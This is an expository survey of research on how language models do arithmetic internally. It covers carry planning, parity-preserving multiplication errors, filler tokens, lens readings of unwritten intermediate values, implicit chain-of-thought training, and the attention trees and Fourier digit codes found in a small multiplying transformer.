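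Writing the highest digit first requires some planning. To start 1002 correctly, the model needs the carry out of the hundreds column, but it doesn't need any of the later digits. So a correct first digit isn't evidence that the model has already worked out the whole answer. In the small transformers that Baeumel and colleagues trained in 2026, writing from the left made the second digit partly readable in advance. Gemma 4 12B also holds the second digit of a two-digit answer while it writes the first, which is only one column ahead.

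Mistakes also give some evidence about planning. If a model had worked out 401 for 246+155 and then slipped on the first digit, it should write 301. Baeumel and colleagues found that a model that wrongly starts with 3 tends to write 391, the result of leaving out the carry from the units. For 256+142 = 398, a model that wrongly starts with 4 tends to write 400. No single carry mistake produces this answer, since an extra carry from the units would give 408. The model seems to produce remaining digits that fit the 4 it has already written while keeping the total close to 398.

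## Whether language models multiply step by step without writing

The shortcut that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36+59, combining the last digit with a rough estimate, hardly helps with multiplication. Finding 95 from its last digit requires an estimate that is off by less than 5, or about 5%. For 47×86 = 4042, the same margin is about 0.12%, and for 4721×8306 = 39,212,626 it is about one part in eight million. A model that gets long products right must therefore find the middle digits another way, and long multiplication is the obvious candidate. Bai and colleagues specially trained a model that stores digit products, so transformers can learn something like long multiplication, but it is much less clear whether general language models do.

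### Which digits come out right

A model can approach a digit of the answer from below, by working out all the digit products and carries that affect it, or from above, by estimating the whole product. For 4721×8306, the two routes compare like this:

| Column k | Answer digit | Digit products that affect it | One unit in this column, as a share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 16 | 26% |
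| 6 | 9 | 16 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 0.0026% |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.00026% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.000026% |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.0000026% |

The last digit depends only on 1×6. Rounding the factors to 4700 and 8300 gives 39,010,000, which has the correct first two digits, 39. The middle digits take more computation. To get the 1 in column 4, a model must either estimate the product to about one part in 4,000 or account for 13 products of single digits and the carries they cause.

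*Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, examined this difference in terms of surface patterns, using a measure called relative information gain. This is the share of the uncertainty about an answer digit that is removed by knowing certain input digits. Knowing the last digits of the two factors removes all uncertainty about the last digit of the product, and knowing their first digits removes much of the uncertainty about its first digit. A model could learn both patterns from examples without learning a procedure for the middle digits.

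Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that two models from 2023, Llama 2-13B and Mistral-7B, often gave the first digit of a product correctly and confidently but failed on the last, even though finding it only requires multiplying the factors' last digits. For two five-digit factors, Llama's average confidence in the correct last digit was 0.13, barely better than a random guess. When the text already contained the correct higher digits, Llama's confidence rose to 0.43, and Mistral's rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

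Long multiplication produces the last digit first, so these results count against the two models using that method. But they don't show that the models lacked the fact 1×6 = 6. A model that writes from the left must also detect when it has reached the units column, and correct higher digits may make that easier.

Training on multiplication removes this weakness at the last digit. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy across the answer's digits formed a U shape during training, nearing 100% at the first and last digits while still below 10% in the middle.

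Model size also affects the kinds of mistakes models make. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The small models did better on problems that appear often in text, which suggests that they memorized answers. The larger models made more structured mistakes, and some of their wrong answers still had the right last digit. The larger models also lost more accuracy than the small ones when any digit of one factor times any digit of the other came to ten or more. A model that only recalled whole answers shouldn't do worse on those problems, unless they are also rarer in its training text. The pattern fits a method that works on digits, but doesn't show which one.

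### Mistakes that keep the right parity

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) examined such mistakes column by column. Five small open models had to answer 16,991 multiplication problems immediately, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average, and its wrong tens digits nearly always had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. A wrong digit chosen at random would match 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

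| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

In Qwen3.5-2B, the pattern was nearly as strong in the hundreds digit of three-digit by three-digit products, where the model got only 26.5% of answers right. The pattern did not appear in Gemma or Llama, perhaps because they solved too few problems.

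Bolton and colleagues connect the pattern with the circles that other researchers have found, and suggest that models track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. But a circle with period 2 would not be enough to explain the pattern, because it only represents whether the whole product is odd, which depends on the units digit and not the tens digit.

A model could determine that the tens digit of 47×86 = 4042 is even from remainders after division by 4, without computing 24, 56 or their sum. Since 47 leaves a remainder of 3 and 86 leaves 2, their product leaves the same remainder as 3×2 = 6, which is 2. The product ends in 2, and a number that ends in 2 leaves a remainder of 2 only if its tens digit is even, as in 22, 42 and 62. A model that computed the column total 84 imprecisely might also get its parity right, so the errors alone don't show which method a model used.

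They also tested the noisy-carry formula that Wen and colleagues fitted to addition, which predicts mistakes where the carry potential is close to a whole number. For two-digit factors in Qwen3.5-2B, the best fit was worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74), and mistakes occurred across the whole range of potentials.

A simple noisy carry is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of errors, but the model may still have a carry. In multiplication, a model can also get a digit product wrong, and those mistakes need not cluster anywhere. The potential also varies far more in multiplication, reaching 17 for 99×99, while it stays below 3 for a sum of three numbers. The formula assumes constant noise, but even in addition the noise grew with the number of addends.

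In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues attribute this to carries, but a slightly high or low estimate of the whole product would also cause off-by-one errors. They also found that products without carries were right more often. These products, such as 40×22, consist of small digits and zeros, so they should be easier by almost any method.

### Training on the steps

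Deng and colleagues tested more directly whether language models use the steps of a written method. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit multiplication, with only the question and the answer, and put spaces between the digits so that each became a separate token. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the intermediate results of four methods. For 47×86, these would be:

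| Method | Examples of intermediate results | Average change in accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multiplication | 4×86, 7×86 | +17.45 points |
| Lattice | 40×80, 40×6, 7×80, 7×6 | +18.35 points |
| Egyptian (doubling) | 2×47, 4×47, 16×47 | +10.45 points |
| Repeated addition | 47+47+… | fell, to about 5% |

The intermediate results in the lattice method are products of single digits with their zeros attached, and those in the standard method are the partial products taught in school. The models had become better at both without any training on them.

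The researchers then reversed the order, training the original models on the intermediate results and testing them on the full multiplication. Accuracy fell in both models for all four methods. Gemma's accuracy fell by 6.1 points after training on the standard method, 10.7 on the lattice method and 20.3 on repeated addition. Llama's fell by 3.7 points after training on the standard method. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models can identify partial products but don't use them to multiply. They add that a model would probably use only one method at a time, so improvement on three at once looks like a by-product.

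That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The three methods overlap, since a model that gets better at 7×86 is likely to get better at 7×80, and 16×47 is a two-digit multiplication, which the models had practised. The reverse test has a different weakness, because training on 7×86 does not teach a model to add partial products, and narrow training can damage related skills. The researchers also did not examine the models' internal computations. A model might compute 7×86 on the way to 4042 without being able to give it as an answer, or it might answer "7×86=" correctly using a part of the network that it does not use for the longer problem.

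The same steps help when the models write them out. In a related experiment, accuracy was 73% without written steps, 86% with the steps of standard multiplication, 94% with the lattice method and 98% with doubling. So the models can use partial products in the text, but it is still unclear whether they form them when they write no steps.

Deng and colleagues propose instead that models learn direct mappings from groups of input digits to output digits, which they call subgroups. In 48×39 = 1872, the digits 8 and 9 determine the final 2. The 7 depends on all four input digits, through 8×3, 4×9 and the carry from 8×9. A model would learn the first mapping early and the second late, which would produce the U shape.

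To test this account, they changed the task so that the correct answer was the product times a fixed number. With a factor of 4, for example, the models had to learn "13×10=520". This left the possible answers as varied as before, and accuracy changed by less than 4 points for factors of 2, 4 and 8. When the answer was only the last digit of the product, accuracy rose by 18.9 points in Gemma and 10.7 in Llama. They take this as evidence that the variety of possible answers determines how hard the task is, regardless of the arithmetic used to produce them.

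Long multiplication would also lead to the second result, since the last digit needs one digit product instead of four. The first result is better evidence for their view, because multiplying by 4 adds a step to any written procedure. But a network could learn to include a fixed factor during training, for example by learning 28 in place of 7, and then multiply as before. The subgroup account and long multiplication are also more similar than they appear. A reliable mapping from all four digits to the 7 has to give the same output as the column total, and the account doesn't specify how the network computes that output.

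### Long products in large models

Results from larger models show how much written steps matter. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models with different settings for reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. It counted an answer as correct if the first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Addition, maximal reasoning | Addition, least reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning |
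|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 76.6% | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.0% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 92.4% | 74.6% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 82.2% | 42.2% | 20.6% |

At the lowest reasoning settings, Qwen and DeepSeek did no reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini were set to minimal reasoning and may still have written some working. Of the four models, GPT-5 multiplied best with full reasoning and worst with the least, so skill with written steps doesn't seem to carry over to answering immediately.

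A model that scores low on such a test may still compute intermediate results. It might get every digit product right but make a mistake in a carry, and the whole answer is then marked wrong under exact match. It might also have enough layers to compute some of the column totals but not all of them.

At least one recent model does much better on shorter numbers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched reasoning off and began each reply with "Answer:", so the models had to give the result directly. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right.

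Memorization cannot explain that figure. A model may well have seen most products of two-digit numbers in training, since there are only 8,100 pairs, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Neither an estimate nor a last-digit rule can supply the middle digits of their products, so Qwen3.5-397B must combine information from nearly all the input digits with high precision. This result is the best behavioural evidence that a general language model computes something as informative as the column totals.

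It could still do so without the digit products of long multiplication. If a model knows two-digit products by heart, it can split 4721×8306 into blocks:

| Block product | Value | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 47×83 | 3901 | 39,010,000 |
| 47×06 | 282 | 28,200 |
| 21×83 | 1743 | 174,300 |
| 21×06 | 126 | 126 |

These add up to 39,212,626, with four products instead of sixteen. A researcher who searched a model using this method for 7×3 = 21 or for single-column carries might find nothing, even though the model was working in steps. Accuracy therefore shows whether a model has a method that works, but identifying the quantities it uses requires examining the model's activations.

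### Extra tokens before the answer

If a model lacks room for intermediate results, extra token positions might help. Baherwani and colleagues put filler, such as a list of animals or the Fibonacci numbers, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the factors. Across 13 models and three tasks, accuracy improved by up to 13 percentage points. They note that Ryan Greenblatt reported similar gains in 2025 for models without special training, including when the extra text repeated the question.

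When the prompt contained no solved examples, filler still helped with multiplication after the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions received no information about 4721 or 8306, so they could not hold the numbers' partial products. This counts against the idea that the network uses filler positions to store partial products, although it could in principle do so when attention isn't blocked. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change how attention is distributed, or that the shift in positions matters.

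The effect also varied with the filler used. In Qwen3.5-397B, Fibonacci numbers raised multiplication accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits brought it close to zero, partly because the model stopped giving short answers. Gains from filler are therefore poor evidence that models multiply in unwritten steps.

Another of their tasks used five to seven nested operations on numbers, each of which needs the result of the one before. Qwen3.5-397B got almost none of these right, though it got 90.6% of four-digit products right. This would make sense if the network does most of a multiplication in parallel. The digits are all available from the start, so a network could compute all sixteen digit products in the same layer. In a nested expression, it can't begin the third operation until it has finished the second. A model can therefore be good at multiplying without being able to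 carry out a long series of steps internally.

### Intermediate values in short calculations

For shorter chains, researchers have read intermediate values directly from the activations. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives a ranked list of the tokens, including words and numbers, that an activation would tend to make the model produce. To build the lens, the researchers measured how small changes in the residual stream at each layer affect the tokens that the model produces at that point or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts.

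Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, correctly completes the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, the lens showed the steps in the right order. The sum 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching confirmed that these values affect the answer at the depths where the lens shows them. Earlier work had found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used an unwritten 9 to complete "(4 + 5) * 3" in a line of code.

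In a second example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some of the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output.

To test how much the model depends on such values, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 then did much worse on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. They interpret this to mean that the model doesn't have to hold intermediate results internally when it can write out the steps. But they also removed directions that don't represent numbers, so the model may have lost other information it needs for word problems.

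The evidence for numbers is also weaker than for other concepts. When the researchers swapped one country for another in the activations, the model usually answered questions about the new country, but swapping number words worked poorly. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the part of the activations that the lens can read, or it represents them along directions different from those of the number tokens.

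These examples clearly show unwritten intermediate results, but the prompt specifies the steps. The expression specifies that 4 and 17 are added first, whereas "47×86=" doesn't specify that 7×8 should be computed. The researchers describe no test of long products. Because the lens can name only single tokens, it could show a digit product such as 56, but not a partial product such as 28,326 in a model that splits that number into several tokens. Even a reading that matches a digit product could be ambiguous. In 47×86, a reading of 42 could be the product 7×6 or the last two digits of the answer, 4042.

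## Training a model to do without its written steps

Fine-tuning language models on partial products as separate problems did not help them multiply without written steps. Two other training methods connect the steps to the answer more directly: the model first learns with the steps, then has to multiply without them. Yuntian Deng (not the Deng of the fine-tuning study) led the work on both.

### Learning from a teacher's hidden states

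Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, start with a teacher, a model that has learned to multiply with written steps. As the teacher writes, it forms a vector at every layer for every step token, and these vectors should contain the working. Training then has three stages:

1. A student model learns to give the answer from the question and a selection of the teacher's vectors, without seeing the written steps.
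2. Another model, the emulator, learns to predict those vectors from the question alone.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train them together on the final answer. This stage needs no written steps, and the pair can drift away from the teacher's method.

The student gets one of the teacher's vectors for each layer. The first layer's vector comes from the first step token, and each higher layer's comes from a token further along, until the top layer's comes from the end of the steps. With these vectors, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, solved all the four-digit by four-digit validation problems. It solved 29.9% when every vector came from the first step token, where the teacher has not yet written any working. Training on answers alone gives about the same result, so the gain seems to come from the steps.

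GPT-2 Small got 97% of four-digit test products right but only 10% of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96% of both. With answer-only training, it got 76% of the four-digit products and 2% of the five-digit ones. Deng, Prasad and colleagues suggested that the smaller model had too few layers for the longer calculation.

### Deleting the steps from the left

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs no teacher or emulator. This is the method now usually meant by implicit chain-of-thought training (ICoT):

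1. Train the model on the question, the full written steps and the answer.
2. Delete the first step token from every example and continue training on what remains.
3. Keep deleting from the left at a fixed rate. For multiplication, the rate was eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data).
4. When no step tokens remain, continue training on the question and answer alone.

If x is the question, z_1 to z_m are the step tokens and y is the answer, the loss at training step t is

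−log P(z_(s+1), …, z_m, y | x), with s = ⌊8t/T⌋

where T is the number of training steps in an epoch. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left to predict.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the method with 12×34. The written steps are the partial products 12×4 = 48 and 12×30 = 360, followed by the running sum 408 in brackets, and then comes the answer, 408. The models read and write numbers with the lowest digit first, so the training text changes like this:

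| Step tokens deleted | Question | Steps left in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 ( 8 0 4 ) | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 ( 8 0 4 ) | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 ( 8 0 4 ) | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | ( 8 0 4 ) | 8 0 4 |
| 9 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 ) | 8 0 4 |
| 11 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

With only two partial products, the running sum is already the answer. In a longer problem such as 917×412, the steps are 1834 + 9170 (11004) + 366800, where 11004 is the running sum held until the last product is added to give 377,804.

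Deleting the written steps from the left leaves later tokens that still depend on the missing ones. In 917×412, the model writes 917×2 = 1834 from the right, starting with the 4. When the 4 is deleted from the training text, the model still has to write the 3, which includes the carry from 7×2 = 14. When all of 1834 is deleted, the model still has to write the running sum 11,004, and to get it right, it has to account for 917×2 in some form in its activations. Each deletion therefore adds a little unwritten work, and the later text still provides a training signal for the result.

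Deng, Choi and Shieber suggest another reason why the direction of deletion matters. Late steps depend on early ones, so if training deletes the late steps first, the model has to do their work in the few positions between the remaining steps and the answer. It can spread the work of the early steps over all the positions in the question. They did not test this explanation directly, but deleting the late steps first did work much worse.

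### Keeping the training stable

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make training collapse. Deng, Choi and Shieber use two devices to prevent this.

The first is to reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after every deletion. The optimizer used, AdamW, scales its adjustments using a running average of past squared gradients, and this average is out of date once a deletion changes the task.

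The second device, removal smoothing, sometimes deletes a few more tokens than the schedule requires. The number of extra tokens, o, is random, with P(o) proportional to e^(−4o). About 98% of the time o is 0, and in the other 2% the model trains on a later stage of the schedule.

They tested these choices on seven-digit by seven-digit multiplication:

| Training | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
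| Full method | fell to zero briefly, then recovered |
| No removal smoothing | fell to zero after about 50 deleted tokens and did not recover |
| No optimizer reset | fell to zero after about 100 deleted tokens and did not recover |
| 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 | training did not converge |
| Deletion from the right | much worse than the full method |

Even with the full method, success depends partly on the random seed. In two runs on nine-digit factors, identical except for the seed, one model learned to multiply without written steps and the other failed.

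### Accuracy and speed

The method worked for much longer numbers than the one with a teacher. These are the results for GPT-2 Small, with exact match on the whole answer:

| Digits | Step tokens | Answer-only training | Teacher's hidden states | Deleted steps | Written steps | Speed with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 46 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |
| 5×5 | 74 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% | 0.14 |
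| 7×7 | 148 | 0% | not tested | 95% | 100% | 0.12 |
| 9×9 | 246 | 0% | not tested | 99% | 100% | 0.09 |

The last column gives problems solved per second relative to the answer-only model. A model with deleted steps runs as fast as the answer-only model because both write only the answer. On nine-digit factors, it is about 11 times faster than a model that writes its steps. The emulator slowed the earlier method to about 70% of the answer-only model's speed. Accuracy was higher for nine digits than for five or seven, probably because of differences between training runs.

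GPT-2 Small's accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers rose from 10% to 95% without added layers, so the number of layers was not the limiting factor. Deng, Choi and Shieber point out that the emulator does all the intermediate work at a single position at the end of the question, while a model trained by deleting the written steps can use every position.

The method reached its limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small's accuracy was zero once all the steps had been removed. With some steps still in the text, it got over 70% of products right at four times the speed of writing them all. Training also takes longer for larger factors, because the number of step tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. At eight tokens per epoch, removing all the steps for nine-digit factors takes 31 epochs.

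### Word problems

The gains were smaller on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

| Model | Answer-only training | Teacher's hidden states | Deleted steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not tested | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | not tested | 51% | 68% |

On word problems, deleting the steps closed 61% of the gap between answer-only training and written steps in GPT-2 Small, 43% in Mistral and only 7% in Phi-3. A likely obstacle is that the steps differ from problem to problem. Every four-digit multiplication follows the same plan, but for a word problem the model must first work out which operations to perform. The length of the steps can't be the main obstacle, because a typical solution has about 20 step tokens, fewer than half as many as a four-digit multiplication.

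### Later work

Much of the later research uses tasks simpler than multiplication, which makes it easier to prove results or repeat experiments many times. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies parity, where the model must decide whether a secret selection of k bits contains an odd number of ones. Gradient-based training on answers alone can't teach a model this from a reasonable number of examples. The written steps combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result remains.

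Huang and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can learn to do without these steps if training deletes a whole round at a time. For 16 bits, this takes 4 stages, while deleting one step at a time takes 15. In their experiment, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, with each layer computing one round. However, they designed the network's attention mask and connections to match the rounds. An ordinary transformer may not learn when training deletes so many steps at once. In seven-digit multiplication, even deleting steps twice as fast made training fail.

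*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used less specialized transformers. Its main task was adding as many as 25 numbers modulo n, with each running total as a written step. Training on answers alone failed, training with written steps succeeded, and deleting the written steps often succeeded. Across 30 random seeds per setting, almost every run either solved the task or did no better than chance. For a given number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones.

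Models learned to do without the steps less often when n was a prime, 11 or 13, than when it was 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can split a total modulo 14 into totals modulo 2 and modulo 7 and track both in parallel, which is impossible for a prime. If they are right, decimal digits are a favorable case, because 10 splits into 2 and 5, two of the periods that researchers have found in Fourier features.

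The gradual schedule may not be necessary either. A single model learned both to answer directly and to write out its steps when researchers trained it from the start on a mix of examples with different numbers of steps remaining, each marked with the length of text to expect.

Other methods replace the written steps with vectors that the model feeds back into itself, so it still makes extra passes but writes no words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports that training such models often collapses as the number of vectors increases, because the vectors become too similar. To prevent this, it adds a decoder, used only during training, that must recover the matching written step from each vector. With GPT-2, the decoder improved a method called Coconut by 8.2%. Another method, CODI, gained 3.0% when the researchers used it with Llama 3.1 8B.

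In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) returned to imitating a teacher's hidden states. They found that these states vary mostly along a small number of directions, and trained the student to match the teacher only along those. Llama and Qwen models trained this way were almost as accurate on mathematical problems as models that write out their steps.

Models may also come to need their written steps less even when training doesn't delete them. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) describes models whose reasoning text first grew and then shrank as they learned a task, and which kept their performance when the researchers removed that text after training. It is less clear how far such training extends to longer reasoning. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found a limit, but its results on standard benchmarks come from a single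 training seed, which is a weakness because the choice of seed has mattered a lot elsewhere.

### Whether the deleted steps survive

After this training, a model may reach the right answer without computing the steps it once wrote. The final stage rewards only the answer, so the model can use any method that produces it. For example, it could get 12×34 = 408 from the column sums 8, 10 and 3, without computing the partial products 48 and 360. GPT-2 Small also has little room to replay 246 step tokens one after another in its 12 layers, even if it spreads the work over the 18 digits of the answer, so it probably does much of the work in parallel.

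The 2023 study contains more direct evidence that the method can change. For word problems, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words. Before the third stage, the translations resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards they no longer made sense, although GPT-2 Medium's accuracy had risen from 9.4% to 21.9%. The model may still have represented the steps in a form that this translation could not recover, but it did not need to keep them in the teacher's form.

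Tsilivis and colleagues also found signs that the models changed their method. Deleting the written steps sometimes worked even in one-layer networks, which can't update a running total 25 times in a single pass. As the steps were removed, the models became less accurate on inputs with unusual totals. The researchers suspect that the network has to take the remainder of many numbers at once and doesn't learn to do this reliably.

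When n = 7, for example, the sum of 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 is usually close to 75 and rarely exceeds 105. A model that adds all the numbers at once could learn the right remainders for common sums but fail on a rare one such as 130. A model that instead reduces its running total modulo 7 after each step never has to handle a number above 12.

Language models may also combine several methods. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes their internal reasoning as a mix of sequential steps and parallel shortcuts. It also mentions models that reach the right answer despite an early internal mistake, in which case the answer can't depend on that step alone.

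To show that a model still computes a step it no longer writes, researchers would first need to find the step's result in the activations. When the model solves 12×34, for example, a probe might read the partial product 48 (12×4). This would be some evidence, especially if the same probe failed on a model trained only to give answers. But the probe might be calculating 48 from the digits, so a convincing test would also need to change the 48 in the activations and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

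For example, researchers could run the model on 13×34 = 442, take the activations that seem to hold 13×4 = 52, and copy them into the run on 12×34 = 408, replacing those that seem to hold 12×4 = 48. If the model adds stored partial products, it should answer 52 + 360 = 412, which is not the answer to either problem. If it still answers 408, either it doesn't use the partial product or the researchers copied the wrong activations.

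A model may also learn intermediate results that never appeared in its training text, such as the digit products Bai and colleagues found in their model.

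## Digit products stored and fetched by attention in a model that multiplies

Bai and colleagues examined what a model computes after training has removed its written steps, and compared it with a model trained on answers alone. In the smallest case they found where the first method works and the second fails, a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer multiplies two four-digit numbers, written lowest digit first. Both models started from random weights and learned from the same 80,800 products, about a thousandth of all pairs of four-digit numbers.

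The ICoT model, which was trained with deleted steps, converged after 13 epochs and solved all 1,000 test problems. The answer-only model got about 81% of the digits right but about 1% of whole products, and 60 epochs of training did not improve either figure. An answer-only model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. GPT-2 Small also has 12 layers and had reached 29% on this task without written steps, but it started from weights learned on ordinary text.

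The two small models have the same architecture and differ only in their training. The UChicago Data Science Institute's summary of the study therefore can't be right to attribute the failure to the lack of "an architecture that lets it store and retrieve intermediate information".

### What each answer digit depends on

In 4721×8356 = 39,448,676, changing the first factor to 4722 adds 8,356 to the answer, which becomes 39,457,032. The lowest five digits all change, so a model that multiplies correctly must use the last digit of the first factor even when it writes the digit in column 4.

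Bai and colleagues tested for such links by replacing one input digit at random and measuring how the model's score for each answer digit changed:

Δ = score of c_k for the original problem − score of c_k for the changed problem

The test changed an input digit and measured the effect on an answer digit, using 1,000 problems for every combination of the two. In the ICoT model, the middle answer digits responded to changes in the low input digits, as they should, but in the answer-only model they did not. This kind of test shows that the answer depends on a digit, but not what the network computes from it.

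In their second test, they looked for the column total t_k, which contains both the answer digit and the carry. They fitted a linear probe to predict t_k from the second layer's vector, after attention and before the MLP, at the position where the model predicts c_k. For columns 2 to 6, the probe's average error was much smaller in the ICoT model.

This is better evidence than a similar probe would be for addition. A linear probe can add two digits that the network stores separately, but it can't multiply them exactly. If a probe reads t_k accurately, the network has probably done most of the multiplication by that point.

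### How the model finds the third digit

The digit c_2 in 4721×8356 depends on three digit products from its own column: 7×6 = 42, 2×5 = 10 and 1×3 = 3, which add up to 55. The column to the right sums to 2×6 + 1×5 = 17 and carries 1, so the total for c_2 is 56 and the digit is 6.

The ICoT model divides this work between its layers. From b_0 onwards, each first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, typically one from each factor, and leaves a combination of the two in the vector at the current position. When the model is about to write c_2, two heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the right pairs:

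| Position | Digits combined there | In 4721×8356 | Column of the product | Second-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_0 | a_2 and b_0 | 7 and 6 | 2 | 3 |
| b_2 | a_1 and b_1 | 2 and 5 | 2 | 3 |
| b_2 | a_0 and b_2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| b_3 | a_0 and b_1 | 1 and 5 | 1 | 4 |
| c_0 | a_1 and b_0 | 2 and 6 | 1 | 4 |
| c_0 | a_0 and b_1 | 1 and 5 | 1 | 4 |

Head 3 also attends to c_1, and head 4 attends to a "#" sign that separates the question from the answer. Bai and colleagues don't say which pairs those two positions hold.

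They call the whole structure an attention tree. Its leaves are the input digits. The first layer joins the digits in pairs, and the second layer joins those pairs. The attention patterns contain a similar tree for each of the eight answer digits.

A position can hold a pair only if both digits have already appeared, so no pair that includes b_2 can be stored before b_2. The pairs at c_0 are probably also there because the model predicts c_1 at that position, and those two digit products make up the column sum s_1. The model can then reuse the same stored vector for c_2.

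The model fetches the products of column 1 again, even though it has already computed that column's total, because of its two-layer design. Attention in the second layer can read only what the first layer produced at earlier positions, so later positions can't read a column total formed in the second layer. The only part of the total they can use is the digit in the text, so the model has to reconstruct the carry for each new digit.

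The list omits a_0×b_0, here 1×6, which also affects the carry into column 2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model might reuse digits it fetched at other positions, or that head 3 attends slightly to a_0. They add that this product matters little for c_2. Ignoring it would change c_2 by at most 1, but would still make the digit wrong in roughly one problem out of six.

The model could also get this information from c_1, which it has already written and which head 3 attends to. The carry from the units is never more than 8, so it equals (c_1 − s_1) mod 10. In the example, s_1 is 17 and c_1 is 7, so the carry from the units is 0.

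The tree also suggests that the model works by columns and does not replay the deleted steps it once wrote. Those steps were rows of long multiplication, such as 4721×6 = 28,326 and 4721×50 = 236,050, but to write c_2, the model combines digit pairs from three different rows. However, the researchers did not use a probe to search for the rows.

### Why a head's output is a weighted sum

An attention head computes a weighted average. It converts the vector at each position into another vector, multiplies it by the share of attention that the position receives, and adds up the results. If a head gives a share α of its attention to the digit a_i and the rest to b_j, its output is

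α·A_i + (1−α)·B_j

where A_i and B_j are the converted codes of the two digits, leaving aside their positions. Each digit has ten possible values, so there are 100 possible outputs. A set formed by adding every member of one set to every member of another is called a Minkowski sum.

This gives the outputs a nested shape. If α is 0.8, the ten values of a_i produce ten clusters, arranged in the shape of the digit codes. Inside each cluster, the ten values of b_j form a copy of the same shape at a quarter of the size. Bai and colleagues found such nested patterns when they plotted the head outputs in three dimensions.

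The pattern confirms that these heads combine two digits, but any head that splits its attention between two digits in fixed proportions would produce it, whatever the task. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of an image model, uses the same term for a related effect, in which the outputs of several heads add up.

### Ten digits on a prism

The codes themselves have a regular shape. Bai and colleagues fitted them with six Fourier terms, the kind that Kantamneni and Tegmark used for numbers in language models:

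1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)^n

where n is the digit. The last term is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. In the model's last layer, the three directions with the most variation correspond to this term and the two with period 5. Together they place the digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other:

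| Angle | Even digit | Odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 5 |
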